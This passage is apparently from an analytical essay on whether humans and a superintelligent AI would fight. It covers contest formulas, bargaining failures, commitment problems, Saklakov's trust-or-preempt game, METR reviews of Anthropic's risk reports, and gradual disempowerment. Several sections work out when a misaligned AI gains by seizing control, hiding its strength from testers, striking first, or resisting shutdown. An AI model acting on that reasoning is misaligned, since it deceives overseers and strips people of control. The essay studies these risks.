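The obvious evidence is wars between very unequal human opponents. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Ivan Arreguin-Toft (2005) studied 200 of them fought between 1800 and 2003. In each, the strong side was at least five times as powerful as the weak one, even after he halved its strength to account for great powers' commitments elsewhere. By the raffle formula, the strong sides should have won at least 83% of these wars. They won 71.5%, the rate the formula gives for a side only two and a half times as strong.

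The strong sides also did worse over time. They won 88.2% of the wars in 1800–49 but only 48.8% of those in 1950–99.

Those figures probably understate how much strength helps, because weak sides that expect to lose often avoid fighting. Jorge Ramos-Mercado found in *Reasons for Peace* that the aggressor's military advantage was smaller in disputes that led to war than in disputes that didn't. Weak states that do fight may also have some strength that a count of soldiers misses. We therefore can't infer from a list of wars how a randomly chosen weak country would do against a strong one.

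In Fearon's model, a side wins a war by taking everything, but in practice a strong side often loses because it withdraws. Ramos-Mercado notes that North Vietnam and the Taliban both ended up in government against the wishes of the United States, and that weak sides often get their way without a clear military victory. In the model's terms, neither needed a good chance of beating the American army, because each raised c_A, the cost of the war to the United States, above what the war was worth.

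Outcomes like these can take a long time to settle. Arreguin-Toft's publisher, describing the book, says the United States won its war in Afghanistan in a few months, while the Soviet Union lost there after a decade. The Taliban were back in power less than twenty years after the American invasion.

Alexandre Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, gives more examples of wars between states of very unequal power, including the Soviet Union against Finland in 1939, the United States against Japan in 1941, and the United States against Iraq in 1990 and 2003. In each case the stronger state had at least three times the weaker one's material capabilities, and in one case it had 77 times as much. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with about five times Ukraine's capabilities, most analysts expected a quick victory. The attack on Kyiv failed, and the war was still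 going two years later.

Ukraine had barely resisted the same much larger neighbor in Crimea eight years earlier. Its army had improved by 2022, but the stakes were also different. Ukraine could survive losing Crimea, but now its capital was under attack. That fits Haun's account of when weak states fight.

Debs explains why a strong state might want such a war even if the weak one would make concessions. In the model, the two sides bargain twice. If the strong side wins decisively in the first round, it never has to concede anything again, so it makes a harsh demand and hopes its opponent will collapse. The weak side refuses, hoping to survive the first battle and then outlast an enemy that cares less. Haun describes a similar case from January 1991, when the White House worried that Saddam Hussein might *accept* its demands and leave Kuwait with his best troops intact.

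An AI might reason the same way about people who could cause trouble again later. But Debs's model requires that the weak side have some chance of surviving the first battle, and a wider gap in power makes that battle more likely to be decisive. This reason for war is therefore weaker at the wide gaps that Goldstein's analysis doesn't cover.

### Choosing the formula

The raffle formula is one of several in use, and at extreme ratios the humans' chance of winning depends heavily on which one we choose. A common variation raises r to some power first. If r is 999, humans have about one chance in 33 of winning when we take its square root, and about one in a million when we square it.

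Jack Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* sets out a formula in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio. Suppose one side has three divisions and the other has two. Under the raffle formula, the larger side has a 60% chance of winning, and this stays the same if both armies grow tenfold. Under a simple version of the difference formula, its chance rises from about 73% to over 99.9%. An AI with only one and a half times humanity's resources could therefore be nearly sure to win if both sides were large enough.

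Sung-Ha Hwang tested both kinds of formula on battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, and reported no consensus on which is better. Those battles were all between human armies. Nobody has data on what happens when one side is 999 times as strong, and it isn't obvious what that ratio would mean for an AI that had few weapons but could outthink every general.

### Whether the human cases carry over

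Gaps in power between human opponents are small compared with the gap between people and ants. Arreguin-Toft measures power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, so a country with a little over three times as many people and soldiers as its neighbor counts as ten times as powerful. The neighbor is at a serious disadvantage, but its soldiers can still do everything the enemy's soldiers can, including hiding, laying ambushes and guessing the other side's next move.

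Arreguin-Toft argues that weak sides do best when they fight differently from the strong side, for instance by answering a conventional invasion with guerrilla war. This works as long as the strong side can't adapt quickly. A superintelligence probably could, and it might also find people hiding in mountains or crowds.

Other explanations of why weak sides win apply even less well to an AI. An older one, by Andrew Mack, is that the strong side has less at stake and tires of the war sooner. Arreguin-Toft finds that this explains individual defeats better than the trend. Some writers add that democracies dislike casualties or hesitate to kill civilians. An AI would have no voters or grieving families, and a misaligned one might have no scruples either. Weak sides in the Cold War also had help. Arreguin-Toft reports one view that American and Soviet support was so constant that no conflict of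 the period was truly unequal. Humanity as a whole would have no outside ally to arm it, except perhaps another AI.

A strong side with little at stake can also quit a war, as the Americans did in Vietnam. An AI whose goal required the Earth's surface couldn't quit without giving up that goal, so humans would have to do far more damage to make it stop.

Yet if an AI still depended on people, they would have an advantage that most weak states have lacked, because the AI would damage itself by killing them. Mohseni notes that people can affect an AI through what they supply to it, such as labor and chips, as well as through any harm they do. The United States didn't depend on the North Vietnamese to run its power stations. If humans still ran the AI's power stations, c_A would be high before any fighting began and would stay high until the machines could maintain themselves.

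Suppose the AI's dependence on humans and the threat of sabotage raised c_A to 0.05. Against an AI 999 times as strong, humans could then keep up to 5.1% of the land, 34 times what they could keep when c_A was only 0.0005. Nearly all of that share would come from the damage they could do rather than their chance of winning. The AI could reduce that share without attacking anyone, by building spare power stations and learning to make its own chips.

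## When humans and AI could still fight a war

While an AI was still building those spare power stations, people could hurt it by shutting down the ones it relied on, and it might be able to hurt them in return. A war requires each side to be able to hurt the other. That is possible only in Goldstein's middle range, where an AI could launch cyberattacks, drones or biological weapons but would still have to take account of how humans might respond.

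How long the range would last depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose it begins when an AI has a 1% chance of beating humanity and ends when it has a 99% chance. If each side's chance equals its share of the total strength, the AI's strength relative to humans has to grow about 9,800-fold, or a little over 13 doublings. At one doubling a year, that takes 13 years. But suppose AI systems speed up their own development, so that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The range then lasts two years, and the part from even odds to 99% takes just over a week.

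If AI moves quickly through the range of capability in which a war is possible, there are fewer occasions for one to start, but also less time to negotiate. The range may not end sharply, because strength isn't a single quantity. An AI could be far better than people at breaking into computers and still need people to replace a burnt-out electrical transformer. People could then hurt it long after it had overtaken them at almost everything else.

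### Whether AIs would need a government

A war also needs sides, and AIs have no government to raise an army. Goldstein replies that they could build a government in stages. They might begin by going on strike against the companies that employ them, then pool money for research that benefits them all, vote online on joint decisions, and pay for a police force to protect AI systems from attack. Once that force could hold off a small state, the AIs could tax one another to expand it. A very large corporation that looked after the interests of AIs might become as powerful without these steps.

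Goldstein also argues that AIs could fight without a government. Most wars today are civil wars, which also cause most war deaths, and guerrillas can disrupt a country without much central control. Goldstein counts any large-scale, sustained violence in pursuit of a goal as war, whether it comes from one AI, many copies of it or a loose alliance. Copies of one AI might find it easiest to act together because they would reason alike. AIs from rival companies might never unite, and some might fight for the humans.

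### Disagreement about who would win

Even in the middle range, both sides would usually do better to make a deal than to fight. According to Goldstein, one reason they might fail to reach a deal is that they disagree about who would win.

Suppose a war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of the land. The AI puts its chance of winning at 0.8, so it wants at least 0.7 of the land. Humans put the AI's chance at only 0.5, so they will concede no more than 0.6, and no division satisfies both. When each side is optimistic about its own chances, the bargaining range disappears if their estimates differ by more than the combined damage from fighting, which here is 0.2.

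A disagreement that large is plausible, because nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into odds of winning a war. There has never been such a war to learn from, and wars between humans are an imperfect guide because, for example, disease kills soldiers but doesn't affect software. Developers don't write an AI's strategies, so they can't look them up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

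Goldstein accepts that both sides might find the odds equally hard to judge, in which case they could still agree on a rough estimate. But humans and AIs may analyze the same evidence differently, and each has a reason to bluff. Goldstein also expects people who think of AI as a docile tool to be overconfident and put their own chance of winning at 100%. In the example, they would concede at most 0.1 of the land. People who wrongly believed they were sure to lose would give up far more than they had to, which makes war less likely.

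### Promises that would not last

Two sides that agree on their chances of winning a war can still fight if those chances are about to change. Suppose humans hold half of all resources and would have an even chance of winning a war today. They expect AI to become so strong that their share and their chance of winning will both fall to 1%. In a war today, each side would lose 20% of one period's resources, and the winner would keep everything, now and in later periods.

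If the later period counts as much as the present one, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.8 to humans. Waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51, so striking early looks rational. The AI could still avoid a war by giving up more now. If it let humans have 0.8 of today's resources, waiting would be worth 0.81 to them, and the AI would also be better off than if it fought.

But the later period could be much longer than the present one. The last column of the table shows what each choice is worth to humans if the later period counts nine times as much as the present one.

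| Choice | Later period counts the same | Later period counts nine times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Wait, keeping half for now | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Wait, getting everything for now | 1.01 | 1.09 |

With the longer future, humans do better by fighting even if the AI offers them everything it has today. If the alternative is keeping half for now, an 8% chance of winning would be enough to make fighting worthwhile.

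Both sides would prefer this war to be replaced by a deal in which the AI promises to leave humans 0.48 in the later period. Humans would get 4.82 in all and the AI 5.18, while a war is worth 4.8 to each. But by then the AI could take 0.99, and nothing would make it settle for less. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one of them can't credibly promise to keep it later. Goldstein's examples of attacks meant to stop a rival from growing stronger include Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

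An AI that can do the same arithmetic knows that humans have a reason to attack. If they attack, it gets 4.8. If it strikes first and the surprise raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, it gets 5.8. But if humans suspect nothing and leave it alone, it gets 0.5 + 9 × 0.99 = 9.41. The AI therefore gains most by hiding its strength until the shift is complete, and would strike first only if it thought humans were about to find out.

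Even an AI with nothing to hide would have trouble showing through tests that it is weak, because a strong AI pretending to be weak could get the same results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, concludes that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists among its limitations that these capabilities might be stronger, and that models might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

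Goldstein expects power to shift because AI becomes more capable with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI increasingly helps to build better AI. Sudden jumps may be the most dangerous, since two sides can keep adjusting a deal while power shifts gradually. Some deals would also shift power themselves. If humans and an AI disagreed about whether it should be allowed to improve itself, or whether humans should keep an off switch, whichever side gave way would be weaker in the next dispute.

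The example may make an early strike look better than it is. It sets the total losses from war at two fifths of one period's resources, although a real war could destroy most of what both sides wanted. It also keeps total resources fixed. If AI made the later total 50 times larger, and humans couldn't achieve that without it, waiting would be worth 5 to them and fighting would still be worth 4.8. But they would need to be confident that the AI would leave them their 1%.

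### No agreed place to stop

The remaining cause Goldstein gives better explains why a war might escalate than why it would begin. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by using *focal points*, options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. People asked to pick the same positive number without talking tend to pick 1. Armies do something similar when they stop at a coastline or refrain from using gas.

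In one of Goldstein's examples, each side chooses between limited and total war. Each side's payoff is 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If they choose differently, the side that chose limited war gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to choose it too.

Humans and AI might struggle to become confident that the other side would limit its attacks. Armies spare enemy civilians partly because the enemy could kill theirs in return, but an AI may have no civilians. Its data centres may be in human cities, so people might be unable to attack it without killing other people. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons could also mean little to an AI, because it is software.

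The lack of focal points is better evidence that a war between humans and AI would be terrible than that one would happen. The more a war would harm both sides, the wider the range of deals they prefer to it, and nuclear deterrence depends on this effect.

### Trust or preempt

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would gain by seizing control. In one of the paper's examples, the AI earns one unit of reward at each step and values each later step's reward at 99% of the one before. While it cooperates, there is a 1% chance at every step that humans will shut it down for good. If it seizes control, it takes a one-time penalty and earns nothing at that step, but nobody can shut it down afterwards.

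Cooperating is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25. Seizing control is worth 0.99/0.01 = 99, minus whatever the AI loses in the process. The AI gains by seizing control if it loses less than 48.75 units, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward, in doing so.

Saklakov then gives humans a choice too. They can trust the AI or preempt it by trying to shut it down, while the AI can cooperate or fight.

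| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trust** | Both do well | AI takes control, a catastrophe for humans |
| **Humans preempt** | Humans do moderately well, AI gets nothing | Both do badly |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side would change on its own. If the AI gains by seizing control, trust and cooperation can't be an equilibrium, because the AI would switch to fighting. Humans who expect this will preempt, and the two sides end up in conflict. If the AI would lose by seizing control, trust and cooperation is an equilibrium. But preempting and fighting can also be an equilibrium if the AI does better by resisting than by letting people switch it off. So an AI that preferred peace could still end up fighting people who didn't believe it. Saklakov concludes that developers must give an AI good intentions and also make those intentions evident.

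Saklakov points out that checking an AI's incentives could take an impractical amount of computation, but the game assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. It also includes only one AI and treats the human side as a single player.

Saklakov also assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds, but an AI certain to succeed is already beyond the middle range. If humans would shut the AI down after a failed attempt, it would need about a 51% chance of success for the attempt to be better for it than cooperating, even if the attempt had no other downside.

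The risk of shutdown is fixed in the example, but in practice people could change it. If they lowered it from 1% to 0.1% per step, the largest loss the AI would accept to seize control would fall from 48.75 to about 8. The AI would then have less reason to attack people, but the power to shut it down may be their main protection.

### Remedies and their weak points

To reduce disagreement about the odds, Goldstein proposes better tests of abilities that matter in war, research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. These might prevent a war caused by misjudgment. But they could also bring on a war over a shift in power, because people with an accurate forecast would know how little time they had left to strike.

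Goldstein would deal with power shifts by limiting how fast AI improves and how far AI systems can improve one another. In the two-period example, a limit that kept humans' later share at 0.5 would make waiting worth 5, slightly more than fighting. But every leading company and country would have to follow the limit, and each could get ahead by breaking it. An AI that wanted to improve itself might also consider the limit worth fighting over.

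Goldstein's ideas for focal points include building AIs with bodies, separating civilian AIs from military ones, and giving AI a territory such as Antarctica. Humans could also publish a list that matches each of their cities with a computing cluster they would destroy if the AI attacked that city. The list would deter an AI only if the AI couldn't move its work elsewhere. A territory with its own power stations and factories would give the two sides a border, but it would also make the AI less dependent on people, which would weaken one of humans' best bargaining positions.

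Goldstein also suggests bringing AIs into democracies, or giving them a democratic state of their own, because democracies almost never fight one another. But that record comes from democracies whose voters can't copy themselves. If each copy of an AI had a vote, one AI could make a million copies before an election and decide the result.

### Rights and treaties

The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein argue more fully for another remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that, by default, humans and misaligned AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. This is a harder problem than a lack of trust, because each side would gain by attacking even if it were certain the other would stay peaceful.

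Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, which companies already have. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and the prospect of more trades would give each side a reason not to destroy the other. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety.

Trade would give the AI more to lose from war only while people had something to sell that it couldn't get more easily by force or make for itself. Letting an AI own property could also speed up the shift in power, because the AI could spend its earnings on chips. Rights for AIs therefore look most useful early in the middle range, when human courts can still enforce a contract against an AI.

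Another proposal is to offer a future superintelligence a treaty, perhaps before it exists. Humans might promise not to attack it and to let it have most resources beyond the Earth if it leaves them the planet. This has the same weakness as the promise of 0.48 in the two-period example, because nobody could make the AI keep its side of the bargain when the time came.

Such a treaty could last if the AI would do worse by breaking it than by keeping it. Otherwise, humans would need an AI that kept its promises even when it could gain by breaking them. Developers who knew how to build one would already have solved much of the problem of misaligned AI.

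### Where AI stands in late 2026

Current AI systems are probably still too weak to fight humanity. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's case for the safety of its models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was that the company was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on the company's internal report.

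If the risk is low mainly because AI capabilities are limited, then how fast they are growing matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

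The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR saw more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

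Anthropic has its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

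Cotra also estimates that AI may be letting Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast. Computing power for experiments and training hasn't sped up to match, so the overall pace of progress has only doubled. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would be closer to the two-year passage through the middle range than to the 13-year one.

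Strength in a war depends on power stations, factories and weapons as well as intelligence, so faster progress on tests doesn't translate directly into military strength. Power stations, factories and weapons take longer to build than software takes to improve, so an AI could remain in the middle range for years after it had surpassed people intellectually. It could leave that range much sooner if people had already given it control of the existing ones.

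## How a gap in understanding could hide the conflict

The power gap between people and an AI limits what people could do to it, and the understanding gap affects whether they would think of doing it. Greater power doesn't require greater understanding, since a tiger can kill an unarmed person while understanding far less. If an AI surpassed people intellectually before it controlled many factories or weapons, the understanding gap would be wide but the power gap would be narrow. People could still cut off its electricity if they knew they had a reason to.

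### Three ways to miss an attack

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes how an injury becomes a dispute. The injured person has to notice the injury ("naming") and then hold someone responsible ("blaming") before they can demand a remedy. A dispute begins if the other side refuses. Few injuries become disputes, and most of those that don't drop out at the early steps. People under attack from an AI would also have to notice the harm and trace it to the AI before they could fight back. To bargain, they would also need some idea of the AI's goals.

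Humans might not notice the harm. Felstiner and colleagues describe people living downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom have cancer and don't know it. They also mention shipyard workers who took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. Asbestosis became a recognised disease, and a ground for compensation, only when the workers came to see their breathlessness as a problem. Something similar could happen to the ants in Conitzer's thought experiment, where ants have set humans' goals. Because killing anteaters is rewarding, people might steer ants towards one to kill it at the last moment. An ant would notice only a change of route until it met the anteater.

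People can also notice the harm and miss the cause. In several of Conitzer's scenarios, a fungus spreads through the ant colonies. The ants have no concept of infectious disease and couldn't tell whether somebody had spread the fungus on purpose. Engineers at an Iranian uranium plant were in a similar position when the Stuxnet computer worm damaged their centrifuges. They could see machines breaking while their screens showed normal readings. The military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2024), in *War Becoming Phantasmal*, notes that the attack soon became public knowledge but its origins remain obscure.

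If people miss the cause, they may blame one another. Zweibelson imagines armed, AI-run spacecraft from rival countries passing behind the Moon and out of radio contact. Only debris comes out the other side. If one craft survived and reported what had happened, the country that lost its craft might not believe the report, and the clash could start a war between the countries.

In other cases the attacker is obvious but its aim isn't. When Conitzer's humans find an infected ant, they turn it away from the colony to protect the others. The ant may sense that something is blocking its path, but it can't grasp the idea of quarantine or tell it from being steered towards an anteater. Similarly, an American officer in Vietnam who judged the war by battles won would have known exactly who the enemy was but misjudged what the enemy was trying to do. As Zweibelson explains, Mao's theory of war put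 educating the population first, propaganda second and fighting third. Guerrillas who followed a theory of that kind, as the Viet Cong did, could lose most of their battles and still be making progress.

People can fight a war while misjudging their enemy's aim, as in Vietnam. Such a mistake mainly undermines bargaining, because people can't make an AI a good offer, or work out which losses would hurt it, without some idea of what it wants.

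### A war that people could not recognise

Zweibelson thinks that a superintelligence could wage war in forms that people wouldn't recognise as war at all. The argument runs through two articles from 2023 and the one from 2024:

1. War is a human invention, like religion or art, and not a part of nature, like gravity.
2. Every theory of war has come from human minds, and in every past war both sides knew that they were in one.
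3. A superintelligence could form ideas about war that no human mind could follow.
4. It could therefore wage a war without its human targets ever realising.

Zweibelson relies on the philosopher John Searle for the claim that war is an invention. Whether something is a war depends partly on people's attitudes, whereas a mountain is a mountain whatever anyone believes. Searle imagines a cocktail party in Paris that gets so out of hand that more people die than at the Battle of Austerlitz, and says it would still be a party, not a war.

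Past enemies have disagreed about what war is. The Zulu army that defeated British riflemen in 1879, largely with spears, had its own beliefs about warfare. The Danes mostly resisted German occupation without violence, refusing to accept that losing to an army meant having to obey it. But all of them understood that organised violence was going on around them, and none doubted that they were at war.

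*The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) focuses on the claim about ideas beyond human reach. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker at the top of a whole civilisation. No ruler or government has ever held that position, but a superintelligence might. In Zweibelson's view, ordinary AI could change how people fight, while a superintelligent singleton might "break [the whole human idea of war] completely".

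Zweibelson calls the result *phantasmal* war. In one example, an AI changes an election, slows an economy and stirs up terrorism through millions of undetectable acts, and decides not to tell even the people it works for. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson's other 2023 article, sorts people by whether they understand what such systems are doing and whether they accept it. Ordinary people would no longer understand what a superintelligence was doing. It might protect those who accepted its rule and oppress those who objected. The article tentatively places this stage between 2075 and 2100, which looks late given how fast AI has improved since.

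The first step supports less than Zweibelson needs. Humans also invented the idea of a recession, yet a country can be in one for months before anyone knows, because being in a recession depends on what is happening to the economy. Lawyers treat armed conflict in much the same way, as a question of fact. Searle's party isn't a war, but that is because the guests haven't organised themselves to fight, not because they have failed to notice a war.

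The first step also conflicts with the last. If war exists only while people keep up the idea of it, an attack that no human could recognise wouldn't be a war. Zweibelson counts it as one because "those inflicting it on us" would know what they were doing, so one side's knowledge must be enough. But then a pest controller who thought of the job as a war on ants would be at war with them. Zweibelson regards talk of ants going to war as only a metaphor, since animals can't come up with the idea of war.

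A creature can take part in a war without understanding it. Zweibelson mentions dogs that sniff out bombs for armies but don't understand strategy. The people around the dogs do understand the war, though, so the example doesn't settle what to say when nobody on the losing side does. Suppose an AI sabotages power grids, and engineers who think some software has failed wipe the computers the AI runs on. They have hurt the AI without knowing they have an enemy. Most definitions of war require both sides to fight, and the engineers are only making repairs. If they noticed a pattern and began hunting for whoever was behind it, they would be fighting, even if they never learned what the AI wanted.

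A conflict can still be a war even if one side can't conceive of it. This inability matters because it makes people unlikely to organise against the conflict. A power gap could have the same effect by making resistance useless.

The idea that a superintelligence might replace war with something beyond human concepts is hard to assess. If the new activity still involved killing people or forcing them to obey, they could recognise it and call it war, but if it had nothing in common with war as people know it, there would be no reason to use the word. Zweibelson already uses the word very broadly, because a phantasmal war might involve no physical violence and only change what a population believes. Clausewitz would have recognised the purpose of such a war but not its means, and a definition this broad would also include many advertising campaigns.

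### What ants could ask of humans

Conitzer's thought experiment removes the enemy altogether and supposes that the more capable mind does what the less capable one wants. Its imagined memoirs, written by humans who serve ants, try out different kinds of instruction. The farms that breed anteaters for the pleasure of killing them come from a memoir in which the humans have a goal and plenty of freedom in pursuing it. The other six go as follows:

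| What the instructions allow | What happens |
|---|---|
| Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | Humans never study disease, and colonies collapse when one strikes |
| Free study in spare time, but only the usual help | Humans identify the fungus and go on building bridges |
| Only giving the ants information | Humans can point out food and predators but can't explain infection |
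| Only actions that ants could recognise | Humans turn infected ants away but may not develop a treatment, and many colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | Humans take over other planets to protect the ants, which stay on Earth |
| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council of humans decides, and some ants go into space at close to the speed of light |

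Those ants would be sent into space so that time would pass more slowly for them and they would see other colonies develop faster. The council disagreed about whether the ants would want this, and Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that could form a view about relativity would have to be a very different creature.

The instructions that the ants could check would rule out the help they most need. Looser instructions would allow a treatment for the fungus, but they could also allow anteater farms, and the ants couldn't tell in advance which they would get. Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory instructions, though he concedes that some of the outcomes may not be so bad.

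If the same is true of people and a superintelligence, an AI could greatly harm people while following their instructions, and they might not notice the harm or find its cause. It would be odd to call that a war, since the AI would be trying to do what they had asked.

Unlike the ants in Conitzer's comparison, which never change their instructions, people could tell an AI to stop without understanding what it was doing. That would help only if the AI obeyed and people realised in time that something was wrong.

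### Losing control without an attack

People could also lose control to AI without any AI scheming to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of the work, that need shrinks, and voting and consumer choice lose some of their influence.

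Suppose a company replaces its accountants with cheaper AI. Its competitors do the same to avoid losing business. As wages shrink, the government gets more of its revenue from companies that own AI and less from workers, so it loses less by ignoring them. AI also produces more of the news and entertainment that shape what voters ask for. Changes in each area speed up changes in the others.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may still grow richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle even to meet their basic needs. They compare people's position to that of cattle, whose food and shelter come from a system they can't understand. As a similar case among humans, they cite the tobacco industry, whose product killed its customers while its profits paid for advertising, lobbying and research that cast doubt on the danger.

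People might let this happen because each step saves someone money and anyone who holds back falls behind. They might also fail to notice it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decline in human control could be too subtle to detect until people had already given up their authority. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Such teams could win business by being more efficient, even if their work no longer reflected human values. The change would be easy to overlook because the teams would still include people.

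*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI, when people might instead strike, sue or pass laws. The tobacco case partly supports this objection, since lawsuits and advertising bans did come, though only after decades. Whether a late response would be enough depends on what people could still do by then. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Officials could still hold formal authority after people had lost both.

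It isn't obvious that any of this is a conflict. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists three mechanisms of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales identified. Domination means that AI systems exercise power over people, incapacitation means that they undermine people's ability to get what they want, and disenfranchisement means that they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. The word "conflict" fits domination well enough but fits disenfranchisement badly, because AI systems could make nearly all the important decisions without opposing anyone.

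Felstiner and colleagues distinguish a grievance, in which a person blames someone and believes that something could be done, from a complaint about the weather or inflation, which is against no one in particular. Gradual disempowerment looks more like inflation, because it results from millions of separate decisions. People's interests would conflict with what was happening in the economy, but nobody would yet be fighting over it.

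That would change if people demanded their influence back and didn't get it. Felstiner and colleagues count a delay as a refusal if the person making the claim takes it as resistance. So if a government kept promising to take decisions back from its AI systems and never did, a complaint could become a dispute without any AI refusing anything. The opponents might be other people who benefited from the arrangement.

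### Whether people could catch up

The comparison with ants may exaggerate the gap in understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. Unlike ants, which follow inherited routines, people invent, criticise and improve explanations, and language and science let them build on one another's work.

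The argument relies on the fact that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. If human brains are general-purpose too, a superintelligence might think faster and keep more in mind, but it couldn't have an idea that people were unable to follow. People could make up for their limited memory with paper or machines. A person facing a superintelligence would then be more like a medieval farmer looking at a nuclear reactor than like an ant, because the farmer could learn to understand the reactor.

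Conitzer considers a similar view, that AI will surpass people, but not by so much that they can no longer weigh in on decisions. He thinks it unlikely that humans, who appeared only recently, are already close to the limit of intelligence. He finds it more plausible that language, culture and help from AI could take human understanding much further, but doubts that anyone can be confident that nothing important lies beyond it. His example is quantum physics, which still has no good intuitive explanation after a century. That is weak evidence, since physicists use quantum theory to make very accurate predictions, and some, including Deutsch, think they can explain it. But someone could follow every step of a long calculation without understanding what it was for.

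Even if Deutsch is right, people might not have enough time. Harris imagined a machine that thinks a million times as fast as its makers, so it could do 114 years of human thinking in an hour. If experts took a year to work out what it was doing, it would have had the equivalent of a million years to plan something else. Elon Musk made a similar point when he said that human speech would sound to a computer "kind of like whale sounds", the phrase that gave Zweibelson's article its title.

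People would have more time to understand physical projects. An AI could plan a factory in seconds, but building it would still take months, and people could watch the construction. They would be much less likely to understand a cyberattack before it was over.

The ability to understand also doesn't help people who don't know there is anything to explain. The people living downwind of the test site could have understood radiation if someone had told them about it. Felstiner and colleagues suggest looking into whether those responsible manipulated the information. The engineers in Iran had the training to understand Stuxnet, and the officer in Vietnam could have read Mao. An AI might therefore be able to hide an attack through ordinary secrecy, without using any ideas beyond human understanding.

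This weakens the anthill argument where it relies on understanding alone, because people, unlike ants, might eventually find out what was happening. A war might begin then if they could still fight. A shipyard worker who learned after ten years what had damaged his lungs couldn't undo the damage, but he could sue the manufacturer. People who found out that late what an AI had been doing to them could fight back only if they still had some way to make it stop.

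## What human dealings with ants show

Ants cannot stop people from building on their nests, yet they are still abundant. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss et al., 2022) combined 489 studies and estimated that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or roughly 2.5 million for every person. Together they contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, more than all wild birds and mammals combined and about a fifth as much as all humans. The estimate is probably low because it leaves out northern forests and ants that live underground.

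Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) estimate in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* that all the insects, mites and similar animals in the world's soil have a dry weight of about 200 million tonnes, and that ants make up about a tenth of it. Carbon is roughly half of an ant's dry weight, so this implies about 10 million tonnes of carbon in ants, which is close to the estimate above.

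People who compare humans to ants usually mean it as a warning. Taken literally, though, the comparison suggests that humanity would survive a superintelligence, since people ignore most ants and kill them mainly where they are in the way. Humans who were in the superintelligence's way could still be killed.

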